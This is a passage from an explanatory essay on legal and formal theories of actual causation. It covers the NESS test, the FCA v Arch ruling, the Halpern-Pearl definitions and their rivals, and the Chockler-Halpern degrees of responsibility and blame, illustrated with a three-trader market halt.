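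A defender of NESS can reply that Billy's set is incomplete because it should include the condition that the bottle was still intact when his stone arrived. That condition was not met, so the set does not count and Billy's throw fails the test. But the set guaranteed a broken bottle even without that condition. The condition seems to be added because Billy's stone could not have *caused* the bottle to break unless the bottle was intact.

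Fumerton and Kress describe this as replacing lawful sufficiency with causal sufficiency, and say that Wright is sympathetic to the change. They think it risks making the test circular, because people would already need to understand causation to apply a test meant to explain it.

Wright's account offers an answer. In *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, his reply to the legal philosopher Michael Moore, Wright (2024) defends "generalist" accounts, which treat each case of causation as an instance of a general causal law. We know from other bottles that a stone breaks a bottle by hitting it while it is intact, so we can decide what Billy's stone did without first assuming an answer about this bottle.

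This seems good enough for a court, which usually knows how such things work in general and needs to find out what happened on one occasion. It would not satisfy a philosopher who wanted to know what makes a law causal. Moore thinks that we recognise causation when we see it, and Wright complains that this relies too much on Moore's own intuitions. If two witnesses had different intuitions about Billy, they would have little to argue about on Moore's view, but on Wright's they could at least check whether the bottle was still standing.

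The same problem arises in the trading case if A's and B's sales had already halted trading when C's sale went through. C's sale would still pass the test in the table, because A's and C's units also add up to 3. To exclude C, we would have to include the order of the sales among the conditions, as formal versions of NESS do with structural equations.

Wright (2021), who invented the NESS test, says in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes* that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do so once they hear of it. But in the same year, the UK Supreme Court quoted Wright at length and disagreed with him.

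### Twenty people and a bus

In March 2020 the British government imposed national restrictions because of COVID-19, and many businesses had to close. Some had insurance against interruptions that followed a case of disease within 25 miles. In *FCA v Arch*, their insurers argued that they owed nothing, because the government would have imposed the same restrictions even without any cases within 25 miles of the business.

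The insurers were probably right about what the government would have done. But about 20 circles of that size would cover nearly all of England, and they could have made the same argument about each one. By this reasoning, the disease caused the closures, but the cases in any one circle did not.

The judges answered with an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which 20 people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No individual was necessary, and unlike either of the two fires, no individual was sufficient. The judges thought it absurd to conclude that nobody caused the bus's destruction. They said much the same about company directors who vote unanimously to sell a dangerous product when a majority would have been enough. NESS counts all 20 people as causes, which is the result the judges wanted. If it takes 13 people to move the bus, any 13 of the 20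 form a sufficient set that needs every member, and each person belongs to at least one such set.

The disease involved far more than 20 contributions, and the court discussed what happens when there are 200,000. Some scholars refuse to count trivial contributions, such as a teaspoon of water added to a flood. Wright replies that if a million people each added a teaspoon and we counted none of them, the flood would have no cause. He thinks people hesitate to call a teaspoon a cause because they don't want to hold anyone liable for it, which is a question about responsibility, not causation. The judges thought that whether one event among very many counts as a cause depends on why someone is asking, and they did not accept that causation is purely a question of fact.

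This case concerned insurance policies, so the judges asked what the insurers had agreed to cover. They held that each case of the disease was an equal cause of the restrictions, and that the policies did not require any single case to be a but-for cause. They also overruled *Orient-Express*, an earlier decision about a hotel. Hurricanes had damaged both the hotel and the surrounding area, and as IISTL's *No Joy for Insurers* (2021) explains, either kind of damage alone would have interrupted its business.

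One insurer suggested weighing the cases inside the circle against those outside it, and paying only if the two groups had a similar effect. The judges asked what proportion would be enough, such as 40 or 30 percent, and found nothing in the policies that answered the question.

The decision therefore supports NESS less strongly than the bus example suggests. The judges said that fault and responsibility were irrelevant to an insurance claim, but both would be central to a claim against B for helping to halt trading. A court could accept everything in *FCA v Arch* and still decide that B's one unit was too little to count.

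### A yes is not a share

All three traders would still pass NESS if the exchange had halted trading at 2 units, where A could have caused the halt alone, or only at 4, where every unit sold would have been needed. The verdict also does not reflect that A sold twice as much as B.

Courts decide how much each defendant owes separately from causation, and the amount need not match the size of the contribution. Toulson quotes the legal scholar Sarah Green, who says the usual rule in negligence is that a defendant who contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. Sebok points out that the drafters of section 27 left the division of liability for later, and that a newer Restatement makes two wrongdoers whose acts simultaneously cause a harm liable for "all or part" of the damages. If a court treated the halt as an indivisible injury and B's sale as a wrong, B's operator could owe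 an investor the entire loss for selling one unit out of four. A finding that all three sales were causes would not determine how much of that money the operator could claim back from A and C.

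## Defining an actual cause with structural equations

Defenders of the NESS test could exclude Billy's late stone only by adding the condition that the bottle was still intact, which critics found circular. A structural causal model can express that condition as an equation, which people can check before asking what caused what. Since 2001, computer scientists and philosophers have used these models to write definitions of an actual cause precise enough for a computer to apply. The definitions agree on many simple cases, but not all.

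### Three conditions

Halpern and Pearl published the most influential definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again and made it simpler. Under the 2015 definition, the candidate cause can be one event or several events together. It is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate and the outcome both happened.
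2. Changing the candidate, while holding some chosen set of other variables at their actual values, removes the outcome. The set can be empty.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

Let X be the candidate's variables, W the variables that the analyst holds fixed, w their actual values, and φ the outcome. Condition 2 then requires some alternative setting x′ such that

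(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.

This says that in model M and context u, setting X to x′ and W to w makes φ false.

When W is empty, condition 2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes it is a cause. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

Suzy and Billy's case shows why the analyst holds variables fixed. Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. The equations are

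SH = ST,

BH = 1 if BT = 1 and SH = 0, and BH = 0 otherwise,

BS = max(SH, BH).

Both throw, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

| Change | Held at its actual value | SH | BH | Does the bottle shatter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy does not throw | Nothing | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Suzy does not throw | BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Billy does not throw | Nothing | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Billy does not throw | BH = 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

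The second row shows why Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's stone did not in fact hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. The same argument doesn't work for Billy, because it would require holding SH at 0 when Suzy's stone did in fact hit.

Holding variables fixed has a use beyond getting the right answer about Suzy. Halpern and Pass admit that it seems ad hoc at first, but they defend it by pointing out that it lets an analyst isolate one route by which a cause acts. Suppose a loan applicant's gender affects both her salary and how reliable the bank thinks she is, and both affect the bank's decision. Holding the bank's opinion of her reliability fixed shows the effect of gender through salary alone.

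Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe another bank, which checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else outright. It rejects Alice, who has bad credit. Neither her gender nor her credit score passes the but-for test, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her score or a woman with a better one. But Alice never failed a credit check. If we hold that fact fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Her credit score is not a cause, because improving it makes no difference whichever facts we hold fixed.

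### The trading halt under the 2015 definition

A's sale is a but-for cause, so it is a cause by itself. B's sale is not a but-for cause, even with A's and C's sales held at their actual values, so it is not a cause by itself, and neither is C's.

B's and C's sales together are a cause, because removing both prevents the halt and removing either alone does not. Changing A's sale alone prevents the halt, so A's and B's sales together fail condition 3 and are not a cause. The halt therefore has exactly two causes, A's sale and the pair of sales by B and C. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause", and thinks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in this sense.

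Records of the order of the sales could separate B from C. Suppose they show that A sold first, then B, then C. Let T2 be 1 if the second sale triggers the halt, which happens when a + b ≥ 3. Let T3 be 1 if the third sale triggers it, which happens when T2 = 0 and a + b + c ≥ 3. Then H = max(T2, T3), and in this case T2 = 1 and T3 = 0. If we hold T3 at 0 and set b to 0, trading does not halt, so B's sale is now a cause by itself. Setting c to 0 changes nothing, so C's sale is no longer part of a cause.

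Adding a variable like T2 can also mean that an agent no longer counts as a cause. In Halpern's forest fire, when either the lightning or the arsonist's match would have been enough, the two are jointly a cause. Suppose the modeller adds a variable, N, which is 1 if the match is dropped and there is no lightning, and writes the fire as FF = max(L, N). The forest burns in the same situations as before, but now the lightning is a cause by itself and the match is not part of any cause. Halpern considers this a feature of the definition, because adding N shows that the modeller cares whether the lightning was responsible. The exchange's records justify adding T2 and T3, and a modeller who adds N should have similar evidence about how the fire started.

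### Why there are three versions

The 2001 version let the analyst set other variables to values they never had. To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, the analyst could imagine that Billy hadn't thrown, and whether the bottle broke would then depend on Suzy's throw. But the analyst could equally imagine that Suzy hadn't thrown, which would make Billy's throw a cause.

Halpern and Pearl therefore added a second requirement. With the candidate at its actual value and the imagined changes in place, the outcome must still occur even if we restore any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw doesn't meet this requirement, because if Suzy doesn't throw and we restore BH to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole although Billy throws.

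Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 version in 2003. A prisoner dies if one man loads a second man's gun and the second man shoots, or if a third man loads and shoots his own gun. The first man loads the second man's gun, the second does not shoot, and the third loads and shoots his own. The 2001 version wrongly counts the first man's loading as a cause of death, because the analyst can imagine that the second man shot and the third did not, in which case the death depends on the loading.

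The 2005 version rules this out by requiring the outcome to occur even when the analyst makes only some of the imagined changes. If the only change is that the third man doesn't shoot, the prisoner survives, because the second man didn't shoot either. The loading is therefore not a cause.

Other philosophers found counterexamples to the 2005 version:

- **The bodyguard.** In a case based on one by Hiddleston, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The antidote counts as a cause of survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. Hall describes a similar case, in which something counts as a cause because it would have stopped a threat that never existed.
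- **The lamp.** In Weslake's example, three switches each have positions −1, 0 and 1, and a lamp lights if at least two switches match. The first is at 1 and the others are both at −1. The first switch matches neither of the others, but it still counts as a cause. If the second had been at 1, the lamp would have depended on the first.

Both verdicts depend on imagining something that did not happen. The 2015 definition allows only actual values for the variables held fixed, so neither the antidote nor the first switch is a cause by itself. The antidote and the assassin's change of heart together are still a cause. The same restriction rules out as causes the losing votes in the 17–2–0 election described earlier. Halpern says that any ten of the winner's supporters form a cause of the victory, but eight are enough, because moving eight votes to the runner-up makes the count 9–10.

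For the trading halt, the 2001 and 2005 versions give the same answer as the NESS test. If C had sold nothing, the halt would have depended on B's sale, so B's sale is a cause by itself, and by the same reasoning so is C's. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the 2015 definition is a cause under both older versions.

Under the older versions, whether an agent is a cause also depends on what other agents could have done. Halpern describes two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. If the larger polluter's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, the smaller polluter is not a cause under any version. If the larger polluter could have dumped 50, the smaller one becomes a cause under the older versions. It seems wrong that whether one company is a cause should depend on an option the other didn't take. Under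 the 2015 definition only the larger company is a cause either way, although Halpern notes that for legal purposes we would typically want to count both.

### The same equations, different verdicts

Hall describes an engineer standing by a railway switch. She flips it, and the train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives just as it would have anyway. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the train to arrive.

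Let F be 1 if she flips the switch, and let R and L be 1 if the train takes the right or left track. Then

R = F, L = 1 − F, and arrival = max(R, L).

The train did not take the left track, so L is 0. If we hold L at 0 and set F to 0, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so flipping the switch is a cause under the 2015 definition. If a single variable represents which track the train takes, flipping the switch is not a cause, because no value of that variable puts the train on neither track.

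In the earlier story, Billy lets Suzy throw first but would have thrown if she hadn't. Suzy's stone hits if she throws, Billy's hits if she does not, and the window breaks if either stone hits. These equations are the same as the train's except for the variable names. Nearly everyone thinks that Suzy's throw caused the window to break, but most philosophers think that flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive. No definition that uses only the equations and the actual values can match both judgements.

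The same problem arises in the bodyguard case. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both are true. Similarly, a house burns down if either of two fires reaches it, and both do. The two cases have the same equations, but people call each fire a cause of the house burning down and don't call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival.

### Normality

One solution adds information that the equations leave out, such as the ranking of normality that Halpern and Hitchcock used to exclude the 99 doctors. Under their extended definition, a changed situation can show that something is a cause only if that situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. A train that takes neither track is less normal than one that takes the right-hand track, so flipping the switch is no longer a cause. The bodyguard's antidote is no longer a cause either, because a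 poisoned coffee without an antidote is not at least as normal as a harmless one.

In another variant of the bodyguard story, the assassin adds poison only because the antidote is already there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poison fixed, the victim's survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition. Halpern avoids this result by appealing to normality, since the test relies on a situation with poison but no antidote, which contradicts the story.

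The ranking can also change the verdict about the trading halt. Suppose contracts required B and C to sell one unit each. To show that their sales were jointly a cause, we have to imagine both breaking their contracts, which is less normal than what they did. A's sale would then be the only cause.

This seems reasonable, but *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (Beckers, 2026) gives a pair of cases that is harder to deal with. In the first, from Hitchcock, a trainee assassin shoots someone while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the second, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses her nerve. The two cases have the same equations, and it is natural to say that each trainee caused the outcome. But it is more normal for neither assassin to shoot than for a murder to take place, whereas it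 is less normal for neither surgeon to operate than for an operation to succeed.

Beckers uses these cases against a different definition, but they are equally a problem for Halpern and Hitchcock's extension. If the ranking follows moral norms, the extension implies that the trainee assassin caused the death but the trainee surgeon did not cause the patient to survive. So with a ranking that leads to the right result in the train case, someone who did exactly what she should have done can end up with no credit.

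### Rival definitions

*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) traces the disagreement to two ideas of causation. One is dependence, where the outcome would have been different without the cause. The other is production, where the cause brought about the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break only in the second sense, because the bottle would have broken without it.

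The formal version of NESS centers on production. A set of values is sufficient for an event if the event's equation gives that result whatever values the other variables take. One event directly causes another if it belongs to a sufficient set of actual values that would not be sufficient without it. An event is a NESS cause of an outcome if a chain of direct causes leads from the event to the outcome.

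Suzy's throw directly causes her stone to hit, and her stone hitting directly causes the bottle to shatter. No such chain connects Billy's throw to the shattering. His stone did not hit the intact bottle because Suzy's had already hit it, and her hit was sufficient to prevent his whether or not he threw. The equation for BH (Billy's stone hitting) includes the condition that the bottle is intact, so nobody had to decide in advance that his throw was not a cause.

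The formal NESS test counts flipping the switch as a cause of the train's arrival, because a chain runs from the flip to the right-hand track to the arrival. Beckers and Vennekens therefore added the condition in 2018 that some alternative to the candidate cause would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome. Leaving the switch alone would also have been a NESS cause of the arrival, by way of the left-hand track, so flipping it is not a cause. Unfortunately, the condition also excludes Suzy's throw. If she had not thrown, her stone would not have stopped Billy's from breaking the bottle, so not throwing would also have been a NESS cause.

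In 2021 Beckers relaxed the condition by comparing the alternatives only along the same chain. Under this "counterfactual NESS" definition, Suzy's throw is a cause again, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle through different variables. But flipping the switch also becomes a cause again, because the left-hand and right-hand tracks are different variables.

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition combines dependence and production. It has three main requirements:

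1. The outcome depends on the candidate once the analyst sets certain other variables. These can take any value, but only if changing the candidate would not have affected them. Every change must be needed.
2. The effect passes along a chain in which every intermediate event is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. The alternative to the candidate would not have met the same two requirements.

Flipping the switch affects both tracks, so the analyst cannot set either of them separately. The train arrives whether or not the switch is flipped, and the flip is not a cause of its arrival. When Suzy and Billy both throw, her throw has no effect on whether he throws, so the analyst can set BT (Billy's throw) to 0. Whether the bottle shatters then depends on Suzy's throw.

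The table compares the definitions on the same cases. For the train, it uses the model with a separate variable for each track.

| Definition | Suzy's stone arrives first | Flipping the switch | Two fires, each sufficient | Trading halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Cause | Cause | Each is a cause | A, B and C are each causes |
| Halpern, 2015 | Cause | Cause | Jointly a cause | A is a cause; B and C are jointly a cause |
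| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Not a cause | Not a cause | Each is a cause | A, B and C are each causes |
| Counterfactual NESS, 2021 | Cause | Cause | Each is a cause | A, B and C are each causes |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | Cause | Not a cause | Each is a cause | A, B and C are each causes |

Lee and Bareinboim believe theirs is the first definition based only on structural causal models to get all the standard cases right, but that depends on which cases count as standard. When Billy waits to see whether Suzy throws, her throw affects his, so under their definition the case is just like the train and her throw is not a cause. To restore the usual verdict, they suggest that the modeller either describe the outcome as "Suzy's stone broke the window" or treat Billy's decision as a free choice and cut its connection to Suzy's throw. The second option follows a legal doctrine under which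 a voluntary act by someone else can break a chain of causation. Both are reasonable, but the modeller has to recognise that the case needs one. Their definition also counts the bodyguard's antidote as a cause, a problem they leave to a separate ranking of normality.

### Seven definitions by the same two philosophers

Andreas and Günther published seven definitions between 2020 and 2025. In the latest, the analyst starts with a description that leaves open whether the candidate cause and the outcome happened, but includes as many of the other facts as possible. The candidate is a cause if adding it to this description guarantees the outcome, and if any independent fact the analyst had to leave out is "deviant" rather than normal, for example because it violated a norm.

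To test whether B's sale is a cause, we would record that A sold and leave out C's sale, because including it would already guarantee the halt. Adding B's sale then guarantees the halt, so B's sale is a cause, provided that C's sale was deviant. If a contract required C to sell, C's sale was not deviant, and B's sale is not a cause.

Andreas and Günther call this approach "factual difference-making" and present it as an alternative to both counterfactual theories such as Halpern's and regularity theories such as Wright's. Beckers proves that their latest definition gives the same verdict in every case as one of Andreas and Günther's own regularity theories. He also proves that it is equivalent to a version in which the analyst supposes that the candidate cause did not happen, which makes it a counterfactual theory as well. Beckers accepts that, in general, two definitions can give the same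 verdicts and still differ on what causation fundamentally is, but he points out that Andreas and Günther argue for their approach mainly by comparing verdicts.

Their explanation of the difference between the trainee assassin and the railway switch has also changed. In several earlier papers they distinguished the two by structure alone, because the assassin's model has an extra variable for the supervisor's readiness to shoot, and they criticised other definitions for failing to do the same. Since 2024 they have relied on deviance to handle some versions of the switch. This gives the wrong answer about the trainee surgeon, because her supervisor's readiness to operate was not deviant. If they relied on structure alone again, their later definitions would give what they consider the wrong answer about those versions of the switch.

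### Starting from a purpose or a broader language

In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) tries to avoid relying on examples. Under most definitions, one ignores a backup such as Billy in some way and then checks whether the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Beckers asks why anyone should care about that dependence after ignoring something real. He answers that causal claims help people communicate and learn causal models. People are rarely certain of every detail of a model, so they have reason to consider simpler models that are also consistent with what they know.

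In his models, an equation can allow more than one result. To simplify a model, the analyst removes some connections between variables without losing any existing dependence, and adds as little new dependence as possible. In Suzy and Billy's case, the analyst can remove the connection between Billy's stone and the bottle. The bottle then shatters if Suzy's stone hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause.

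This approach also helps with chance, which was a problem for the NESS test, but it does not settle the dispute about switches. Beckers says the verdicts are almost identical to those of his earlier definition, and Lee and Bareinboim show that flipping the switch still counts as a cause.

Halpern and Pass keep the idea behind the 2015 definition but remove the need for a causal model. They require only a way to evaluate counterfactuals and a language for stating the facts held fixed. This lets an analyst consider causes that the 2015 definition cannot express, such as "B or C sold" or "Alice believed that the vaccine was effective". It also allows "backtracking", in which supposing that an event had been different changes our view of what came before it.

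If the language contains only combinations of simple facts about variables, the results match the 2015 definition, but a richer language can change them. For example, suppose an analyst can hold fixed the true statement "B and C sold the same amount." If B had sold nothing, C would then have sold nothing either, and trading would not have halted. B's sale would therefore meet the condition that it makes a difference, even though C's sale is not part of the candidate cause. An analyst using the broader definition should say which kinds of facts they were willing to hold fixed, and why.

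### How hard it is to calculate

To test one event under the 2015 definition, a computer may have to try many sets of variables to hold fixed. With 30 other variables, there are 2³⁰ possible sets, or more than a billion. Halpern compares the difficulty of the three versions using standard classes from the theory of computation:

| Version | Difficulty of deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|
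| 2001 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | D₁ᴾ-complete; NP-complete if the candidate is a single event |

A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Under the 2015 definition, someone who claims that Suzy's throw was a cause can name BH as the variable to hold fixed, and a computer can check the claim by running the equations once. "Complete" means that the problem is among the hardest in its class, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking a candidate made of several events also requires showing that no smaller part of it would suffice, which raises the difficulty to D₁ᴾ.

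The older versions are harder because the computer must name the imagined changes and also check that the outcome still occurs when it restores any combination of the remaining variables. In the 2001 version a cause is always a single event, so the computer doesn't need to look for smaller parts. The 2005 version is in a different complexity class because its causes can contain several events, which makes that search necessary.

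These results describe the worst case. Lee and Bareinboim prove that their definition is manageable if each variable has few direct causes and the chains between variables are short. They tested it on random models with up to 20 variables. When each variable had at most three direct causes, their program typically took less than a second, while the programs for the 2015 definition and the two NESS-based definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12 variables. The comparison somewhat favours their definition, because the test of the 2015 definition searched for joint causes and theirs covers only single events.

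A trading halt that depends directly on a thousand agents has many direct causes, so a result that requires few direct causes would not help much. An analyst could still solve a simple threshold case by counting units, but cases where agents react to each other in complicated ways would be difficult.

Urbaniak and colleagues sample possible sets of facts to hold fixed instead of trying them all. They score each candidate cause by how often it turns out to matter when the sampled sets are held fixed. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exact score is positive for all actual causes in Halpern's sense and for nothing else. But if the dependence appears only with one rare set, the sample may miss it, and finding it could take as long as checking every set. An estimated score of zero is therefore weak evidence that an agent was not a cause. The method also needs a model that can simulate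 what would have happened, and investigators may not have one.

### Can intuitions settle the dispute?

Most arguments about these definitions begin with a short story and a claim about what people would say caused the outcome. If a definition conflicts with that claim, its critics treat the conflict as a reason to reject it. Halpern doesn't know of any convincing way to prove that one definition is right, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. Beckers goes further, pointing out that there is no consensus about many of the stories and that Andreas and Günther revised judgements they had used as evidence. Beckers has his own definitions to defend, but his point about changing judgements holds whichever definition is best.

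Intuitions can still rule out some definitions. If Suzy's stone hits the bottle first, an investigator who concludes that her throw was not a cause has missed the most important fact about the case. This is a serious problem for Beckers and Vennekens's definition.

Intuitions are much less useful when two stories have the same equations. Any definition that relies on the equations alone will give an unpopular answer about either the train or the story in which Billy waits. Surveys could measure how many people hold each view, but they could not make such a definition fit the popular view of both stories. The modeller has to add something, such as a more detailed outcome or a ranking of normality, and should use the facts of the case to justify it.

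The disagreement about B and C matters less for dividing responsibility than it seems. Their sales are causes under most of the definitions in the table and parts of a cause under the 2015 definition. An analyst who starts by listing possible contributors should include parts of causes, because it is easier to give someone a small share later than to notice that they were missing from the list. The 2015 definition also separates A's sale from the pair, which a plain list of three causes does not.

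## Grading each agent's responsibility and blame

Even if A, B and C all contributed to the trading halt, A's sale may have mattered more than B's, or B may deserve little blame because it did not expect A to sell. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed one number for an agent's degree of responsibility and another for its degree of blame. The degree of responsibility depends on what actually happened, while the degree of blame depends on what the agent believed before it acted.

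### Counting the changes needed

An act is critical if the outcome would not have happened without it, so critical acts are the ones that pass the but-for test. Other causes would have been critical if something else had been different. To grade such a cause, find the smallest number of other changes that would have made it critical, and call that number k. The degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

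A critical act needs no other changes, so its degree is 1. An act that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the election that ended 11–0, one supporter's vote becomes critical if five of the others switch sides, because the count is then 6–5. If only four switched, the candidate would lead 7–4 and would still win after losing one more vote. So k is 5, and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In the election that ended 6–5, every supporter's vote was already critical, so each has a degree of 1. If the count had been 1001–0, each supporter's degree would be 1/501.

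A's sale was critical to the trading halt, so A's degree is 1. B's sale becomes critical if C does not sell, so k is 1 and B's degree is 1/2. C's degree is also 1/2, by the same reasoning.

These figures rely on the 2001 definition of a cause, which lets the analyst imagine that C did not sell. Under the 2015 definition, B's sale is only part of a cause, so Halpern adapted the measure. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) states the adapted version for agents that may act more than once. For each cause that includes at least one of the agent's acts, m is the number of the agent's own acts in the cause, and s is the total number of acts in the cause plus the number of variables that the analyst had to hold fixed. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value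 of m/s among these causes.

A's sale is a cause by itself, so A gets 1/1. B's and C's sales each belong to a cause only as one of a pair, so B and C get 1/2 each. In the 11–0 election, any six votes form a cause, so each voter again gets 1/6.

Engineers use the measure to check computer hardware. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) describes a system that must eventually grant every request, and that grants one request three times. Each grant would be critical only if the other two were removed, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. Calculating exact degrees is impractical for all but very small systems, but the task becomes manageable if engineers look only for causes whose degree is above some threshold.

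### Why the degrees are not shares

The traders' degrees add up to 2, although there was only one halt. The total also changes if we change the number of units that triggers a halt:

| Units needed for a halt | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1½ |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each agent's degree of responsibility measures how close that agent's act was to being critical. The degrees need not add up to 1, because the calculation does not lower one agent's degree when another's is higher.

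Treating degrees of responsibility as shares of the damages can therefore give absurd results. Chockler and Halpern imagine that Suzy and Billy throw stones and break Ned's $100 bottle. If the stones hit at the same time and either alone would have broken it, each person has a degree of 1/2, and charging each $50 seems sensible. But if it takes both stones to break the bottle, each has a degree of 1, so each would owe $100 and Ned would receive $200. Chockler and Halpern also note that if Billy has no money, Ned may be able to recover the full $100 from Suzy.

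We could scale the degrees so that they add up to 1. In the original case, this gives A a half and B and C a quarter each, which happens to match their shares of the units sold. With a threshold of 2, it gives each of them a third, even though A could have halted trading alone and neither B nor C could.

### Objections to the count

The most serious problem is that k counts variables, which the modeller chooses. Suppose five of the eleven voters always follow a party leader, and the modeller adds a variable for the leader's instruction. Changing that one variable switches five votes, which is enough to make each of the other six voters critical. Their degrees of responsibility therefore rise from 1/6 to 1/2, although nobody voted differently.

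Splitting an agent has a similar effect. If A runs as two copies that sell one unit each, each copy needs one other change to become critical, and each gets 1/2. The version that counts an agent's acts together avoids this if the analyst treats the copies as one agent. The two copies' sales then form a cause with two members, both belonging to A, so A gets 2/2 = 1.

Adding intermediate variables to a model can also change an agent's degree of responsibility. In the model that records which sale triggered the halt, B's sale is critical without any changes, so under the original measure B's degree rises from 1/2 to 1, while C's falls to 0. Chockler and Halpern found the same effect with Suzy, whose degree is 1/2 in a simple model and 1 in a model that includes which stone hit. They point out that the degree of 1 requires imagining that Billy throws accurately and still misses. If the modeller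 rules that out, Suzy's degree returns to 1/2. The adapted measure also gives B and Suzy 1/2 in these models, because it counts the variable held fixed.

The number k also doesn't reflect how likely the changes were. C not selling counts as one change whether C decided by tossing a coin or had signed a contract to sell. A modeller can forbid some imagined changes altogether, but the formula can't treat one as more remote than another.

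Finally, the degree of responsibility depends only on the easiest way to make an act critical, not on how many ways there are. The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees instead base degrees of causation on the NESS test, counting the sufficient sets in which an agent's act is necessary. In the trading case, A's sale is necessary in three sufficient sets, B's in one and C's in one. Dividing by the total of 5 gives A 3/5 and the others 1/5 each. If the threshold were 2 units, the counts would still be 3, 1 and 1, whereas the degrees of responsibility would all be equal. But this approach also involves a choice about which sets to count, since counting only those in which every member is necessary gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the original case.

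### From responsibility to blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know what happened and how the world works. An agent deciding what to do usually knows less. To calculate its degree of blame, list the situations that it considered possible before acting, and give each a probability. Then work out what its degree of responsibility would be in each situation if it acted, multiply by the probability, and add up the results:

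degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it).

Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad, an example they credit to the philosopher Timothy Williamson. Ten excellent marksmen shoot a prisoner, who dies. Only one rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each thought there was a one in ten chance that his own rifle was live, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10 × 1 = 1/10.

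An agent can score 1 on one measure and 0 on the other. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility would be 1 and his degree of blame 0. The values would be reversed for any other marksman who had been certain that he had live bullets.

Now suppose B was sure C would sell and thought there was a 0.2 probability that A would sell its 2 units. If A sells, trading halts and B's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If A doesn't sell, B and C sell only 2 units between them and trading continues. B's degree of blame is therefore 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1, although its degree of responsibility for the actual halt is 1/2.

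If B had instead thought that C was as likely to sell as not, whatever A did, B's degree of blame would be higher. When A sells and C does not, B's sale is critical, so its degree of responsibility is 1. B's degree of blame is then 0.2 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.15. Under this definition, an agent is less to blame when it is confident that others will contribute to the harm.

### Whose beliefs should count

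B might have expected A not to sell because B never looked at the market. If A had sold 2 units every morning that month, a reasonable trader might have put the probability that A would sell at 0.9, and B's degree of blame would be 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The formula works with either set of beliefs, so someone has to decide whether to use B's own or those of a reasonable trader.

The doctor who did not know of his treatment's side effect has a degree of blame of 0 if we use his own beliefs, but a high degree if we use the beliefs he would have had after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) makes the same point about a driver who has had several beers and believes he can drive safely. Judging him by his own beliefs would excuse him because he was drunk.

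An agent's own beliefs are more relevant to what it intended, while the beliefs a reasonable agent would have held are more relevant to whether it was careless. If B is a program, the test for carelessness should probably be what a reasonable operator would have believed, because the operator decided what information B would have.

Legal theories have also based blame on what the agent believed after the event. Chockler and Halpern discuss Joe, who sprays his cornfield with an insecticide that raises the chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. A cold costs his neighbour Glenn $300, so before anyone is ill the spraying costs Glenn $30 on average. Glenn then catches a cold. Two thirds of people in his position who catch one would have caught it anyway, so there is a one in three chance that Glenn would have stayed well without the spray. Joe's degree of blame is therefore 1/3, which suggests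 damages of $100. A court that required the exposure to have more than doubled the risk would award Glenn nothing.

### The cost of acting otherwise

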